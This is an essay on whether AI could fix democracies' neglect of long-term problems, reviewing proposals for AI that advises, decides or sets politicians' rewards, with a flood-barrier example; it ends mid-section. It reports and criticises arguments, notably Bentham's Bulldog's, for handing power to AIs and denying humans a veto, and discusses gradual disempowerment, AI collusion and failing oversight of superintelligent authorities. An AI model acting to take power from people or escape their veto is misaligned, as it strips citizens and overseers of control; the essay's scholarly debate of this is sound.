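# Whether a benevolent AI that fixes the incentives of human decision-makers can be justified without overriding democratic choice

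## Why democracies neglect long-term problems, and two ways a machine might help

A long-term problem is one whose remedy burdens people now and mostly benefits people decades later. Climate change is the usual example, but flood defence, pension funding and pandemic preparation are others. Political scientists call democracies' tendency to neglect such problems "political short-termism". In *Longtermist Institutional Reform*, the philosophers John and MacAskill put the planning horizon of most elected officials at two to five years. Official estimates of what a law will cost typically look ahead a few years, or a decade at most.

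Some writers have asked whether artificial intelligence could do better. The bold proposal is to let a machine decide what to do about climate change or the next pandemic, and to require governments to carry out its decisions. A more modest proposal leaves the decisions with people and lets the machine redesign the rewards and penalties they face. It is attractive because it seems to improve the results without removing anybody's vote. Whether a machine could help at all depends on why democracies neglect such problems, and the literature offers three explanations: people know too little, they lack the willpower, or the people in charge gain nothing by acting.

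### Knowledge, will and incentives

James Lovelock, the scientist behind the Gaia theory that the Earth is a living organism, blamed a lack of intelligence. In a 2010 Guardian interview, he doubted that humans had evolved far enough to handle anything as complex as climate change (reprinted in Common Dreams, 2010). The same year he said that "it may be necessary to put democracy on hold for a while" (later quoted in the New Statesman). In his later book *Novacene*, he placed his hopes in a new, inorganic intelligence a thousand times smarter than humans, which he expected to cooperate with them because it could not live above 50 degrees Celsius either. In *How We Are Saving the World with Digital Technology*, the media philosopher Roberto Simanowski (2021) points out that humans are a main cause of the warming, so it is unclear why the machines would still need them.

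Lack of knowledge can lead even intelligent people to neglect long-term problems. As John and MacAskill note, it is rational to give less weight to a benefit that may never arrive, and distant benefits are usually less certain than near ones. Jacobs and Matthews (2012), in *Why do citizens discount the future?*, tested this in an experiment on public attitudes to policy. Citizens discounted delayed benefits largely because they were unsure whether the policy would work over the long run and whether later governments would stick to it. According to WashU's *Preparation versus relief* (2021), the political scientists Bechtel and Mannino likewise traced opposition to spending on disaster preparedness to missing or mistaken information about its advantages, rather than to a lack of personal experience with disasters.

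Doubt about what later governments will do is a special case, because scientific evidence can't remove it. A voter can accept every figure in a climate model and still expect the next government to spend the carbon tax revenue on something else.

Simanowski thinks Lovelock has misdiagnosed the problem. He believes many people already know their way of life is straining the planet but lack the strength to change it. Psychologists call this present bias, as when today's cigarette feels more important than health in twenty years. Simanowski compares the remedy to setting an alarm clock in the evening, which means agreeing to something that will hurt in the morning. He then imagines voters giving an AI the job of holding them to their resolutions, though he calls installing such a dictator democratically a squaring of the circle.

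There is less evidence for weakness of will than its familiarity as an explanation suggests. John and MacAskill report a broad consensus that political actors are impatient, meaning that they prefer a benefit sooner merely because it is sooner, but little agreement on how strong the preference is. Jacobs and Matthews found little sign that impatience shapes attitudes to policy. Gattig and Hendrickx, cited by Gilens, Mendelberg and Short in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (2024), found that people discount uncertain future consequences much less for environmental policy than for their own money. So the smoker may be a poor model for the voter. Weakness of will probably matters most when people can see what they will pay personally, as they often can with climate policy. Gilens and colleagues accept that opposition can be strong in such cases.

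According to the incentive diagnosis, a politician may understand a long-term problem and care about it, but still lose office by solving it. Voters feel the burden before the next election, while the benefits come later, when a successor can take the credit. Firms and donors with short horizons also encourage neglect, as do budget rules that ignore effects beyond the first few years. Future people have the most to gain from solving such problems, but as Ogami (2024) notes in *The Conditionality of Political Short-Termism* when reviewing the arguments, they cannot vote, campaign or protest.

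Disaster spending gives the clearest numbers. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) compared American data on natural disasters, government spending and election returns. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief spending but not for preparedness spending, although each dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $15 in damage. The obvious reading is that voters are short-sighted, in which case politicians have bad incentives only because voters have weak wills.

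Gilens and colleagues reject that reading. In their 2021 survey of 2,932 American adults, 69% would put prevention before relief and 20% the reverse. Majorities of Trump voters and of people who distrust the government also put prevention first. The sample was not random, and the answers did not commit respondents to anything, but real ballot measures on disaster prevention passed about as often as other measures. These findings can be reconciled with Healy and Malhotra's, because Healy and Malhotra counted votes and did not ask what voters wanted. Disasters that lead to relief get heavy news coverage, while floods prevented by a levee get little, so voters could want prevention and still fail to reward the politician who delivers it. If so, politicians can face bad incentives even when voters are far-sighted.

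Politicians may also misjudge their voters. In *Long-term policymaking and politicians' beliefs about voters*, Sheffer, Loewen and Lucas (2023) asked more than 1,500 Canadian local politicians what they would do about a crumbling bridge. One option was a quick repair that would last ten years. The other was a new bridge that would take five years to build and last at least sixty. Most chose the new bridge. Politicians who thought voters focus on the short term were 16 percentage points less likely to choose it than those who thought voters look ahead. Support for the new bridge also fell by about 12 points when the researchers reworded the question to emphasize traffic jams and frustrated residents.

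Pessimism about voters may be wrong. Gilens and colleagues cite a study in which state legislators mistakenly believed that their constituents cared more about relief than about prevention. Ordinary citizens seem to make a similar mistake about each other. In a 2026 survey by Law and colleagues, summarised in Good Good Good's *New study*, Americans wanted government to consider people about 17 generations ahead, but guessed that other Americans would stop at about 13.

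The best test of whether the length of a term matters comes from India, where the first members of the upper house drew lots in November 1952 for terms of two, four or six years. *How Political Term Length Shapes Time Horizon in State Building* (Goto, Matsumoto and colleagues, 2026) scored some 564,000 sentences from the debates that followed by how much closer each was in meaning to words such as "upcoming" and "sustained" than to words such as "previous" and "urgent". Members with longer terms spoke more about the future and about slow projects such as land reform and infrastructure, while those with short terms spoke more about defence and border disputes. Speeches from before the lottery showed no such difference. The effect appeared among elected members but not among those the president had nominated, which suggests that re-election is the cause. However, there were only twelve nominated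 members, so the lack of an effect among them is weak evidence, and talking about long-term projects is easier than carrying them out.

Other evidence is mixed. Sheffer and colleagues found no effect of an approaching election, perhaps because Canadian local incumbents usually win. Ogami reviewed nearly sixty studies and found results in both directions. Ruling parties in 125 countries tended to produce fewer new environmental laws in the year before a legislative election, yet members of the US House of Representatives were more likely to back environmental measures before one. Politicians who feel safe in their seats seem more willing to invest in the long term, though there are exceptions. Cipullo, Franzoni and Klarin (2025), in *Fiscal policy and politicians' term length*, studied American states that moved their governors from two-year to four-year terms. State spending and revenue fell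 by roughly 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points of GDP, mainly where the governor expected a hard race. Much of the fall was in current spending, which fits the suspicion that short terms encourage quick favours but does not show that governors with longer terms invested more in the long term.

Uncertainty and bad incentives therefore both have decent support as explanations for the neglect of long-term problems, while plain impatience has less. Politicians seem to respond less to the date of the next election than to what they expect voters to notice and reward.

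The right remedy depends on the diagnosis. *Measuring time preferences in large surveys* makes this point about voters. If they oppose long-term spending because they dislike risk, reducing the uncertainty should increase their support; if they are impatient, governments would have to change when the costs and benefits arrive. In institutions, ignorance calls for better information or, on Lovelock's gloomier view, a cleverer ruler. Weak will calls for an advance commitment that is hard to escape. Bad incentives call for different rewards, such as the pension bonus that Tyler John, in *Securing Political Accountability to Future Generations with Retrospective Accountability*, would pay decision-makers decades later if their choices turned out well. John and MacAskill think all these causes operate at once and no single reform will deal with them.

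### Three kinds of AI

A machine could supply any of these remedies, and possible machines differ in how much authority they have. An advisory AI informs or recommends, and has no authority over rules or decisions. A decision-making AI chooses the policy and has the authority to put it into effect. A rule-setting AI sets the rules, rewards or penalties under which people continue to make the decisions. Its task belongs to mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies how to choose rules so that people who follow their own interests produce a desired result.

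The reason democracies neglect long-term problems does not settle which kind of AI would help. Someone who blames ignorance might be content with an advisory AI, but Lovelock was not, because he doubted that humans could handle the problem. The distinction between deciding and setting rules can also be unclear. Simanowski imagines an AI that tracks who has used up a personal budget of air miles. If the AI cancels a traveller's next flight, it has decided for her, whereas if it triples the price, it has set a rule, and she can still fly only if she can afford to.

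### Two views of what democracy is for

Whether any such machine is acceptable depends on what makes democracy worth having. On the instrumental view, the quality of its results justifies it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Democracy* gives the example of John Stuart Mill, who argued that rulers must take more people's interests into account when more people share power. The economist Amartya Sen observed that no substantial famine has ever occurred in an independent democracy with a relatively free press, because politicians there have reason to respond to the poor. Arguments from results can also go against democracy. Plato wanted philosophers to rule because he believed most people think badly about difficult questions. Mill's and Sen's arguments are weakest on long-term problems, since both depend on the affected people having some power over the government, and people not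 yet born have none.

On the procedural view, the way a democracy decides justifies it at least in part, whatever the results. *Extrinsic Democratic Proceduralism* (Destri, 2020) describes this as the claim that a democratic process is valuable in itself. Peter Singer defends this view by arguing that people who each insist on their own plan for a shared life are each claiming to be dictator, and that an equal vote is a fair compromise among those claims. Thomas Christiano argues that people need to be able to see that their society treats them as equals, and that an equal say makes this visible. Niko Kolodny worries that whoever has more power to use force over others stands above them in status. Arguments from self-government, such as Carol Gould's, have the awkward implication that if a person has the right to make some bad choices about her own life, a people has the right to make some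 about its common affairs, which might include neglecting a flood defence.

Many positions lie in between. David Estlund, for example, holds that democratic procedures have authority because they do better than chance, and better than any other system that all reasonable citizens could accept. Results therefore matter in his view, but they are not the only test.

The procedural view is based on legitimacy, the right to rule as distinct from the ability to rule well. A pure instrumentalist can compare an AI with a parliament by how well each governs. A proceduralist will want to know who authorized the AI to govern, even if it never makes a mistake.

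### The flood barrier

In a hypothetical case, a country can build a flood barrier that costs 100 now and prevents 400 of damage in year 20. Discounting converts that later benefit into its value today. At 3% a year, it is worth 400 / 1.03^20, or about 221, which exceeds the cost by 121, so the country should build the barrier. Above roughly 7.2%, the benefit would be worth less than the cost, so even this simple calculation depends on a judgment about how much the future counts.

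The minister in charge has just begun a four-year term. The whole cost of the barrier falls within that term, and the benefit arrives sixteen years after it ends. Building the barrier would reduce her political payoff by 10 units, through lost votes and goodwill, while doing nothing would leave it unchanged. If she follows her own interest, she won't build it, even if she knows every figure in the previous paragraph.

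The decision-making AI orders the barrier. The country gains 121, and the minister no longer has a say. The rule-setting AI leaves the decision to her but rewards her for building. The reward must be worth more than 10 units to her. With a reward of 12, she ends up 2 units better off by building, and she can still refuse. The advisory AI publishes the calculation, which changes her payoff only if somebody reacts. If Gilens and colleagues are right that voters favour prevention, and the only problem is that they seldom hear about it, publicity alone could eliminate her 10-unit loss.

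The example favors all of the machines because it assumes that the figures are correct and undisputed, and that the reward costs nothing to provide. Under these assumptions, the decision-making AI and the rule-setting AI produce the same barrier and the same gain of 121, and differ only in who gives the order. A pure instrumentalist therefore has no reason to prefer either. A proceduralist may think the minister's signature makes the decision democratic, or may think it is a formality because a machine that picks her rewards has in effect picked her answer. It remains open whether the rule-setting AI can provide the benefit of the decision-making AI without taking away what democracy protects.

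## The case for a machine that makes the decisions

Few writers want a machine to govern, and those who do disagree about how much it should decide. Sætra (2020), in *A shallow defence of a technocracy of artificial intelligence*, would let citizens choose their society's goals and leave the policies to a machine. Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, would eventually let AI choose most of the goals as well. Neither writer thought the AI of the day was ready to govern.

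### The magical decision box

Sætra, a Norwegian scholar, imagines a society that has found a box of unknown origin. People feed it goals, constraints and information, and it returns policies. Rigorous tests show that these policies serve the chosen goals much better than those of human experts, and nobody has found a major error. But nobody can work out how the box reaches its answers, even with hindsight. Sætra asks whether the society should use it.

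The box stands in for a future AI, which lets Sætra set aside whether such an AI is possible. His argument has three premises. The first is that a society should judge policies by its own fundamental moral values, and that the first task of politics is to find out what those values are. The second is that the society should enact the policies that do best by that standard. The third is that AI is better than people at finding and enacting such policies in certain areas, including science, engineering and complex economic questions. He provisionally concludes that AI should have the power to make policy.

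Sætra calls this a technocracy, but his technocrats have power only over means. Citizens or their politicians still decide what a good society is. The defence is "shallow" because its premises establish little until they have survived some objections, and because he sets aside problems such as bias, privacy and personal freedom.

Without the word "enacting" in the third premise, a society could accept the whole argument and still want only an advisory AI, which would find the best policies and leave a parliament to pass them. To justify giving the machine power, Sætra needs a reason to think people would not act on good advice. He mentions that politicians tend to pursue their own interests even when their job is to serve the public. The minister in the flood barrier example is such a politician, so better advice would not get her to order the barrier, but a machine with no seat to lose would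 order it.

### Sætra's five objections

The first objection Sætra considers comes from Aristotle, who thought people were political animals and could flourish only by governing themselves. Sætra replies that Aristotle also ranked the philosopher's life above the statesman's, and he doubts that citizens are very active in politics now. If a good life required full participation, representative government would already fall short. He even expects his scheme to increase participation, because a debate about basic values is easier to join than one about the details of policy. His example is WeBuildAI, in which participants helped design an algorithm for transporting donated food. The service became more efficient and people thought the outcome fairer, but distributing donated food is very different from running a finance ministry.

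The next objection is that people will not regard a government as legitimate unless they take part in it. Sætra replies that if the machine made the decisions, everyone would be equally free to argue about values and equally excluded from making policy. He adds that not everyone ties legitimacy to participation. Hobbes derived it from a contract that keeps people safe, and instrumentalists base it on results.

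A proceduralist would not be satisfied, because Sætra's version of the objection concerns what people would accept, and a government can lack legitimacy even when its subjects are content. Excluding everyone equally from decisions is also a weak form of equality, since the subjects of an absolute monarch have it too.

Sætra argues that the objection that machines cannot be moral, and so should not make decisions that affect human lives, would rule out self-driving cars and even automatic brakes. A machine that can't be moral can't be corrupt either, which he counts as an advantage over politicians. He thinks what matters is who answers for the machine's decisions.

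The fourth objection is that nobody can fully control a machine whose reasoning nobody understands. Sætra would judge the machine by its results. He says politicians already rely on economists whose methods they can't follow, although the philosopher John Danaher thinks this doesn't justify making decisions even more opaque. Judging by results is especially slow for long-term problems. The imaginary box has an excellent record when the story begins, but if a real machine ordered the flood barrier, the first result would take twenty years, and even then the only evidence would be that no flood had happened.

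The remaining problem is accountability. Politicians now answer for their officials, but they could hardly answer for a machine they don't control. Sætra suggests making the manufacturers legally responsible, or setting up a human council to supervise the machine and set its goals. His preconditions include such supervision, human control of society's values, and a backup in case the machine fails. He notes that Covid-19 disrupted many machine-learning models trained on normal behaviour.

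He also admits that a real AI differs from the box because somebody makes it. If the box had simply appeared, no group would have special reason to object to its rule. But profit-seeking developers make most AI, and it may end up reflecting their values.

The scheme is weakest where it separates goals from means. Whether the flood barrier is worth building depends on the discount rate, and a goal such as "protect future citizens at reasonable cost" does not settle which rate to use. If the machine picks the rate, it makes the kind of moral judgment that Sætra reserves for people. If the council picks it, the council has largely decided whether to build the barrier, and everyone who pressured the minister will pressure the council instead.

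### Handing over the goals as well

Bentham's Bulldog is the pen name of a utilitarian blogger who wrote the handoff essay as a visiting scholar at Forethought, a research organisation. "Handoff" means letting AIs make most high-stakes decisions. The essay is about a time much further off than the flood barrier, when AIs are far cleverer than people and somebody has to decide what to do with the resources of space. These AIs would revise their values as they reflected, rather than preserve the values people hold now.

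Bentham's Bulldog expects AIs to be more virtuous than people. Humans evolved without regard to morality, whereas developers can build AIs with moral aims, so there is no obvious limit to how honest or compassionate an AI could be. Bentham's Bulldog considers current models already friendlier and more reflective than people, and would generally prefer the decisions of Anthropic's model Claude to those of most presidents if Claude were coherent enough to be president. Bentham's Bulldog also argues that a superintelligent AI would be better at difficult factual questions, such as how to contain the dangers of new technology, and could keep up if progress became too fast for human decision-making.

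Only some of this applies to ordinary long-term problems. A government has years to think about a flood barrier, so speed hardly matters, and the minister's figures were already right. The argument from virtue is more relevant, because she lacks a motive, but the evidence for it is thin. A model's reasonable answers to questions about power don't show how it would behave if it had power, and the essay acknowledges that sceptics regard the friendliness as a facade.

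Bentham's Bulldog argues against keeping such an AI as only an adviser. Letting people veto its decisions would be like letting a beginner veto Magnus Carlsen's chess moves, which would not improve Carlsen's play. People would also use their veto in the wrong cases, because the moral errors that remain are mostly the ones they least want to correct. Bentham's Bulldog predicts that people would ignore an AI that told them to take the suffering of wild animals seriously, much as people who conclude that eating meat is wrong rarely stop eating it.

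The chess analogy works because everybody knows that Carlsen is the better player and agrees on what counts as winning, whereas in politics people disagree about who would decide better and what counts as success. The prediction that people will ignore good advice is also more convincing when the advice is strange than when it is familiar. The public already knows that floods are bad, and most of the Americans whom Gilens and colleagues surveyed already preferred prevention to relief.

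The essay proposes handing over power only after certain conditions are met. There should be strong evidence that the AIs are not scheming. They should be good at philosophy, which surveys of professional philosophers could help establish. Their preferences should be stable, except that they should be willing to keep changing their minds for good reasons. They should be intelligent enough for the decisions in question and should have proved themselves on smaller ones, such as running a company. People should also first spend a period making the big decisions in consultation with AI.

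Bentham's Bulldog adds that an early handoff should be reversible through a legal process resembling a constitutional convention. To stop one company or government from building an AI that serves its builder's own interests, the law might also require the leading AIs from several developers to agree on a plan, while investigators check for collusion.

A machine that met all of these demanding conditions would be hard to dismiss. But people would have to judge whether it had met them, including whether it was a better philosopher than they were.

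### What citizens would lose

The obvious objection is that handing decisions to a machine would disenfranchise people, as even a benevolent dictator does. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how people could lose their influence over government without any AI trying to take it.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments serve their citizens because citizens vote and because governments need them to pay taxes, run public offices, serve in the army and obey most laws without being forced. They suspect that this need may matter even more than elections. States that depended on skilled workers and willing soldiers had a reason to build schools and extend political rights, while states that live on oil revenue need their citizens less and can more easily ignore them.

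AI could weaken this dependence in several ways at once. If machines produce most of the wealth, the state can tax their output and has less reason to invest in people. If machines do the work of police and soldiers, there is nobody to refuse a cruel order, and a government with good enough surveillance can stop a protest before it starts. If machines draft and interpret the laws, citizens may no longer understand them well enough to use them. Each step could look sensible at the time, because automation saves money and helps a country keep up with its rivals. Elections might continue but decide less and less. In the milder version, people live comfortably but no longer steer their society, and in the worst version they also lose their basic freedoms.

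Replacing lost wages with government payments from AI profits is an obvious remedy that could make matters worse. Citizens would rely on the state for their income at a time when it no longer needed them for revenue.

This argument is about incentives and has no probability attached. Its closest precedent is the oil states. Kulveit and colleagues admit that it is hard to recognise how much the state's need for people matters, because nobody has seen a society without that need. Still, the logic is close to Sen's argument about famine, so someone who values democracy only for its results also has reason to worry.

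The argument also undermines the safeguards in both proposals. Sætra's council and Bentham's Bulldog's constitutional convention would be of little use if machines ran the courts, the police and the tax office, and no people were left who could take over from them. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, finds a similar weakness in a hypothetical superintelligent authority with limited powers. Accountability, the ability to correct the machine and limits on its remit are supposed to be separate checks. According to Rost, they begin to fail together because they all depend on people's ability to oversee something much cleverer than themselves.

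Bentham's Bulldog accepts that a good handoff might resemble gradual disempowerment, except that power would pass to scrupulous AIs instead of short-sighted profit-maximisers. But Kulveit and colleagues argue that a society can drift away from what people want even if every AI in it follows its designers' intentions. A scrupulous AI might refuse to contribute to this drift, but firms and governments would then be tempted to use a less scrupulous one. Bentham's Bulldog proposes strictly regulating the production of powerful AI, which requires a government that still listens to its citizens.

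The essay has several further replies to the charge of disenfranchisement:

- Most future minds may be digital, and permanent human rule could exclude them all. Giving them political rights would be one way to hand off power, and would extend the liberal tradition instead of breaking with it.
- People could keep control of the solar system while AIs decided what to do with everything beyond it.
- The value of voting may be instrumental. Societies already elect representatives, deny children the vote and develop cancer treatments without asking the uninformed.
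- Billions of beings might benefit for each person who lost political power, which could outweigh the loss.

The first and last replies depend on there being vast numbers of digital minds whose interests count, and have little to do with a flood barrier. The compromise over space is generous, but it leaves the minister in charge of the barrier and does nothing about the long-term problems that democracies neglect on Earth. The comparison with elected representatives is more relevant. But voters can remove a representative at the next election, and a handoff that let them remove the machine in the same way would be much more modest than the one the essay recommends.

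### From knowing better to ruling

Suppose none of this goes wrong and the machine does know best. *Democratic Authority* (Estlund, 2007) denies that this would give the machine a right to rule. Estlund calls this inference the expert/boss fallacy and replies, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor knows more than her patient about his illness, but her right to operate comes mainly from his consent. Most citizens never consented to their government, so political authority must have some other basis, and Estlund thinks superior knowledge is not enough.

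In a debate in the online magazine Cato Unbound (2006), Estlund considered the principle that whoever knows best may make and enforce the laws. Under that principle, Catholics' right to rule would depend only on whether their beliefs were correct, and if they were powerful enough, they could settle that question themselves. Estlund concludes that a claim to expertise can justify power only if a wide range of reasonable people could accept it. That range includes people who are mistaken but excludes the crazy and the vicious. An atheist could therefore be entitled to reject a law based on the Pope's word, even if the atheist is wrong about God.

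Estlund compares democracy to a jury trial, without claiming that democracy is wiser than every alternative. A jailer who privately thinks the jury got it wrong still may not release the prisoner, partly because trials do better than chance. In the same way, an ordinary vote can have an authority that a more accurate machine lacks.

The economist Bryan Caplan, Estlund's opponent in the debate, replied that majorities boss people about too. He asked in Cato Unbound's *The Bossy Majority* (2006): if it is arrogant to do this because you know better, isn't it more arrogant to do it when you don't? Estlund agreed that majorities are bosses. He wrote in Cato Unbound's *On Bosses* (2006) that some bosses are legitimate, but that "because I know best" is not a satisfactory reason.

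The philosopher Jason Brennan avoids the fallacy by arguing from incompetence. In a passage quoted in Econlib's *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*, he argues that when citizens are ignorant or morally unreasonable about politics, this justifies denying them power over others, so he does not have to show that experts are entitled to rule. But the argument does little to justify giving power to a machine. It takes power from some people without giving it to anyone in particular, and it applies to incompetent citizens, not to competent ones whom a machine outperforms.

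A better defence starts from what an expert can do for the people who obey her. Viehoff (2016) develops it in *Authority and Expertise* from Joseph Raz's theory that authority is a kind of service. People have moral duties, perhaps including duties to later generations. If an expert judges what those duties require more reliably than they do, people will fulfil their duties better by following her instructions than by relying on their own judgment. That gives them a reason to obey her, and the argument doesn't need to assume that experts deserve obedience.

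Viehoff thinks this is the strongest argument for obeying experts, but that it normally fails in politics. Obedience helps only if people can reliably tell who the expert is. In a society with many competing views, they often can't, or they have reason to follow different experts.

Sætra's box meets this condition because, in the story, it passed its tests. A real machine could build a record on questions with quick answers, and researchers could test it on past decisions whose results are known. This would be good evidence of the quality of its engineering and forecasts, but much weaker evidence of how well it weighs the interests of future people, because the examiners would first have to agree on the right answer. Rost adds that Raz's theory applies only where people can assess an authority's performance for themselves, and this gets harder as the machine becomes more capable than they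 are.

A machine might have one advantage over Estlund's human experts. Estlund doubted that all reasonable people could accept a division of citizens into the wise and the unwise, partly because educated people might share an unnoticed bias. A machine takes power from everybody alike, though this advantage shrinks once citizens ask which company built it. Donahue (2025), in *AI rule and a fundamental objection to epistocracy*, argues that the most popular objections to rule by those who know best do not apply to AI. He still rejects AI rule, because a people needs the opportunity to build a record of moral achievement together, and a machine that made the decisions would leave them too little opportunity to do so. That would be a real loss even if every decision were right, though it is hard to believe that it would always be worse than a flooded city.

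A defender of the machine can also draw on Estlund's own theory. He holds that people can come under an authority without consenting to it if refusing would have been wrong. Suppose a neighbour who has helped you a great deal needs help cleaning his garage, and you would be wrong to say no. Estlund suggests that you then have a duty to follow his directions, whether or not you agreed to. If a machine could prevent disasters that democracies could not, refusing its authority might be wrong in the same way. However, Estlund says that such a duty does not by itself permit anyone to use force. He also doubts that all reasonable people could agree that any undemocratic arrangement would do better, but he presents this as a conjecture, and he was writing about human rulers.

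The safest defence is that the machine gets its authority from being appointed by elected representatives, rather than from its knowledge. Viehoff distinguishes the reason for obeying an office from the reason for choosing who fills it. A parliament could use its ordinary democratic authority to create an office in charge of flood defence, and then appoint the machine because it was the best candidate.

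That answer holds only as long as they can dismiss it. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) warns that authorization would become unconditional if a supposedly superintelligent agent shaped political decisions, because nobody would seem qualified to resist its judgment. A minister might keep the legal power to overrule the machine, but she would have to explain to voters why her judgment was better than the machine's.

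## The case for a machine that sets the rules

A rule-setting AI would make the minister's position easier. It would change only what she stood to gain by building the flood barrier, so she would have no instruction to overrule.

None of the writers discussed here proposes an AI that sets ministers' rewards, so anyone defending one has to build the case from their separate ideas. The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott argued in the 1970s that governments should bind themselves with rules. The philosopher Tyler John has worked out how a state could pay people for the long-term results of their decisions, with other people judging those results. Computer scientists have started to let AI design rules, mainly for taxes and auctions.

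### Why good intentions are not enough

Kydland and Prescott's *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) considers a government that wants what its citizens want, knows what its policies will do, and takes the whole future into account. The paper shows that if this government picks the best available option each time it makes a decision, it can still do worse than one that follows a fixed rule.

In one of their examples, it would be best if nobody built houses on a flood plain. But once the houses exist, it is best to protect them with dams and levees. People can predict this, so they build the houses, and the government then builds dams that nobody would have wanted at the start.

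King (2006), in *Discretionary Policy and Multiple Equilibria*, turned this story into a small model, which is easier to follow with some figures that fit its conditions. Suppose every family has an income of 100. Living on the plain is pleasant, which is worth an extra 5, but without a dam the floods cut a family's income there to 60. A dam costs every family 20 in tax, wherever it lives. Each family then ends up with one of these totals:

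| | Dam | No dam |
|---|---|---|
| Living on the plain | 85 | 65 |
| Living elsewhere | 80 | 100 |

The best outcome is 100, with nobody on the plain and no dam. But the families choose first and the government second. If everyone has moved to the plain, the government rightly builds the dam, because the outcome is 85 with it and 65 without it. A family that expects its neighbours to move therefore expects to pay for the dam wherever it lives. It would get 85 on the plain and 80 elsewhere, so it moves too. If all the families reason like this, they each end up with 85 instead of 100, even though every family and the government chose the best option available to them.

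A government that could bind itself never to build the dam would prevent this. A family would then get 65 on the plain and 100 elsewhere, whatever its neighbours did. Kydland and Prescott had in mind a law against building on the plain, which also works but takes away a choice. In King's model, the residents would vote unanimously for that law before anybody moved and for the dam afterwards.

King also found that the bad outcome is not inevitable. If families expect their neighbours to stay away, they expect no dam, and moving would be foolish. So a government that decides afresh each time gets 85 or 100, depending on what people expect, while a government bound by the rule gets 100 for certain.

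Economists call the underlying problem time inconsistency, meaning that a plan that is best today will no longer seem best when the time comes to carry it out. Patents raise the same problem. A government should promise inventors a temporary monopoly, but once an invention exists, everyone else would be better off if anyone could copy it. The Nobel Prize's *Popular information* (2004), which explains Kydland and Prescott's prize, gives the example of a government that promises tax cuts for investment and withdraws them once firms have invested.

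This problem is different from ignorance, weak will or bad incentives, and a cleverer ruler may not be enough to solve it. Kydland and Prescott argue that policymakers need rules, but not because they are "stupid or evil". They assume the government already knows everything relevant, so replacing it with a better-informed machine would change nothing. A decision-making AI that chose the best policy afresh every year could build the same unwanted dam.

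Still, this argument for binding governments applies equally whether a person or a machine writes the rule. Rules can also prevent a government from responding to surprises. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* points out that a rule can list different responses to different circumstances in advance, but nobody can list every circumstance. That is one reason later reformers preferred to delegate monetary policy to independent central banks with stated targets.

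Unlike the dam on the plain, the minister's flood barrier was worth building from the start. In her case, time inconsistency threatens the reward. Suppose the country promises her a bonus in year 20 if she builds the barrier. By then the barrier already exists and the bonus looks like pure expense, so a government that does what is best at that moment may keep the money. If she foresees this, she won't trust the promise and won't build the barrier.

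### Rewards that arrive 30 years later

Tyler John's *Securing Political Accountability to Future Generations with Retrospective Accountability* proposes a "futures assembly" of roughly 100 to 600 citizens, chosen at random so that they resemble the population. They would serve a single term of three to five years for about the salary of a national legislator, and spend much of the first year learning. Their duty would be to promote the welfare of future generations, mainly through research, advice and publicity. John considers letting the assembly delay harmful bills, among other stronger powers, but deliberately keeps it weak because governments tend to abolish institutions for future generations that have too much formal power.

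A mandate alone might not keep the members honest, since they would face public pressure and their own impatience. So about 30 years after they serve, a body of auditors would set their pension bonuses according to how well they had served the people who came after them. This retrospective accountability gives a member who serves in 2030 a financial reason to care about 2060.

In *Representing future generations*, John credits MacAskill and Aron Vallinder with the idea of linking pensions to performance and mentions two doubts: public servants may care more about the work than the pay, and they want financial security in old age. Paying the bonus on top of a good salary, as in the later proposal, at least partly addresses the second.

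The bonus can't be delayed beyond people's lifetimes. *Empowering future people by empowering the young?* (John, 2023) proposes assemblies of young citizens, who could collect it much later, although there is no evidence that the young are more willing to support long-term policies. A more ambitious solution is to have each assembly grade the one 30 years before it. The 2060 assembly would grade the 2030 assembly, and the 2090 assembly would grade the 2060 assembly, partly on whether it had graded fairly. To earn its own bonus, the 2060 assembly would have to judge the 2030 assembly as the 2090 assembly would want. The 2030 assembly would therefore have a reason to think about 2090, and the same reasoning can extend to later assemblies.

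John considers two models for how the chain of assemblies ends. In the "Final Tribunal of Justice", everybody knows which auditors will be the last. Nobody will grade them, so they have no financial reason to be fair. If the assembly before them expects them to be unfair, it has no reason to behave well either, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier assembly, back to the first. The model works only if the assembly just before the auditors is confident enough that they will be fair, and each earlier assembly is confident enough that the next one is confident. John suggests choosing final auditors who are known to care about justice. Juries work reasonably well even though jurors get no bonus for a correct verdict.

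The "Infinite Justice" model has no known last auditor. The scheme could end at any time, but each assembly thinks it likely enough that at least two more will follow. It can therefore expect to be graded, and its graders to be graded in turn, so no assembly has to trust in the goodwill of a distant final jury.

In an appendix to John's chapter, the economist Charlotte Siegmann worked out a condition the scheme must meet to last. Auditors may enjoy being generous with public money. Let γ be the value an auditor gets from giving her predecessors one unit, and let δ be the fraction of a future bonus's value that she loses because she is impatient, might die first, or expects repeal. A unit promised to her is then worth 1 − δ today, and the condition is γ < 1 − δ. Otherwise, each generation needs a larger bonus than the one before to stay strict, and the sums grow without limit.

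If the auditors discount the future at 5% a year and the scheme has a 2.5% chance of repeal each year, a unit due in 30 years is worth about 0.11 today, even ignoring the risk of death. The auditors would therefore have to value their own money at least nine times as much as their predecessors'. John thinks people generally value their own money at least several times more than strangers', which may or may not be enough. The auditors must also believe that they can perform well enough to earn the bonus and that their successors will understand the scheme.

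Even when all these conditions hold, honesty is only one possible equilibrium (a pattern of behaviour that nobody can gain by abandoning alone). In a corrupt equilibrium, every assembly pays its predecessors in full whatever they did, and expects the same from its successors. An assembly that became strict would gain nothing, because its successors would pay it anyway.

John gives three reasons to expect the honest equilibrium. People who hold an office tend to follow its mandate. The honest pattern is the only one anybody will have explained to the members, so it is the natural one to settle on. And voters would abolish a corrupt assembly, which would cost its members their bonuses.

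The threat of abolition is the weakest of these. Voters can punish a corrupt assembly only if they notice what it neglected, and few people notice a missing flood defence until there is a flood. John also wants a temporary body of auditors to pay what is owed even if the state abolishes the assembly. That makes the promise more believable, but abolition would no longer automatically cost members their bonuses. John admits that nobody has tried anything like this scheme, and thinks it might extend political horizons to between a hundred and a thousand years.

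### The barrier with a delayed reward

The minister could receive the same kind of promise. She loses 10 units now by building the barrier, so an immediate and certain reward of 12 would be enough. But nobody can judge a barrier's results on the day it opens, so suppose the reward comes in year 20 instead.

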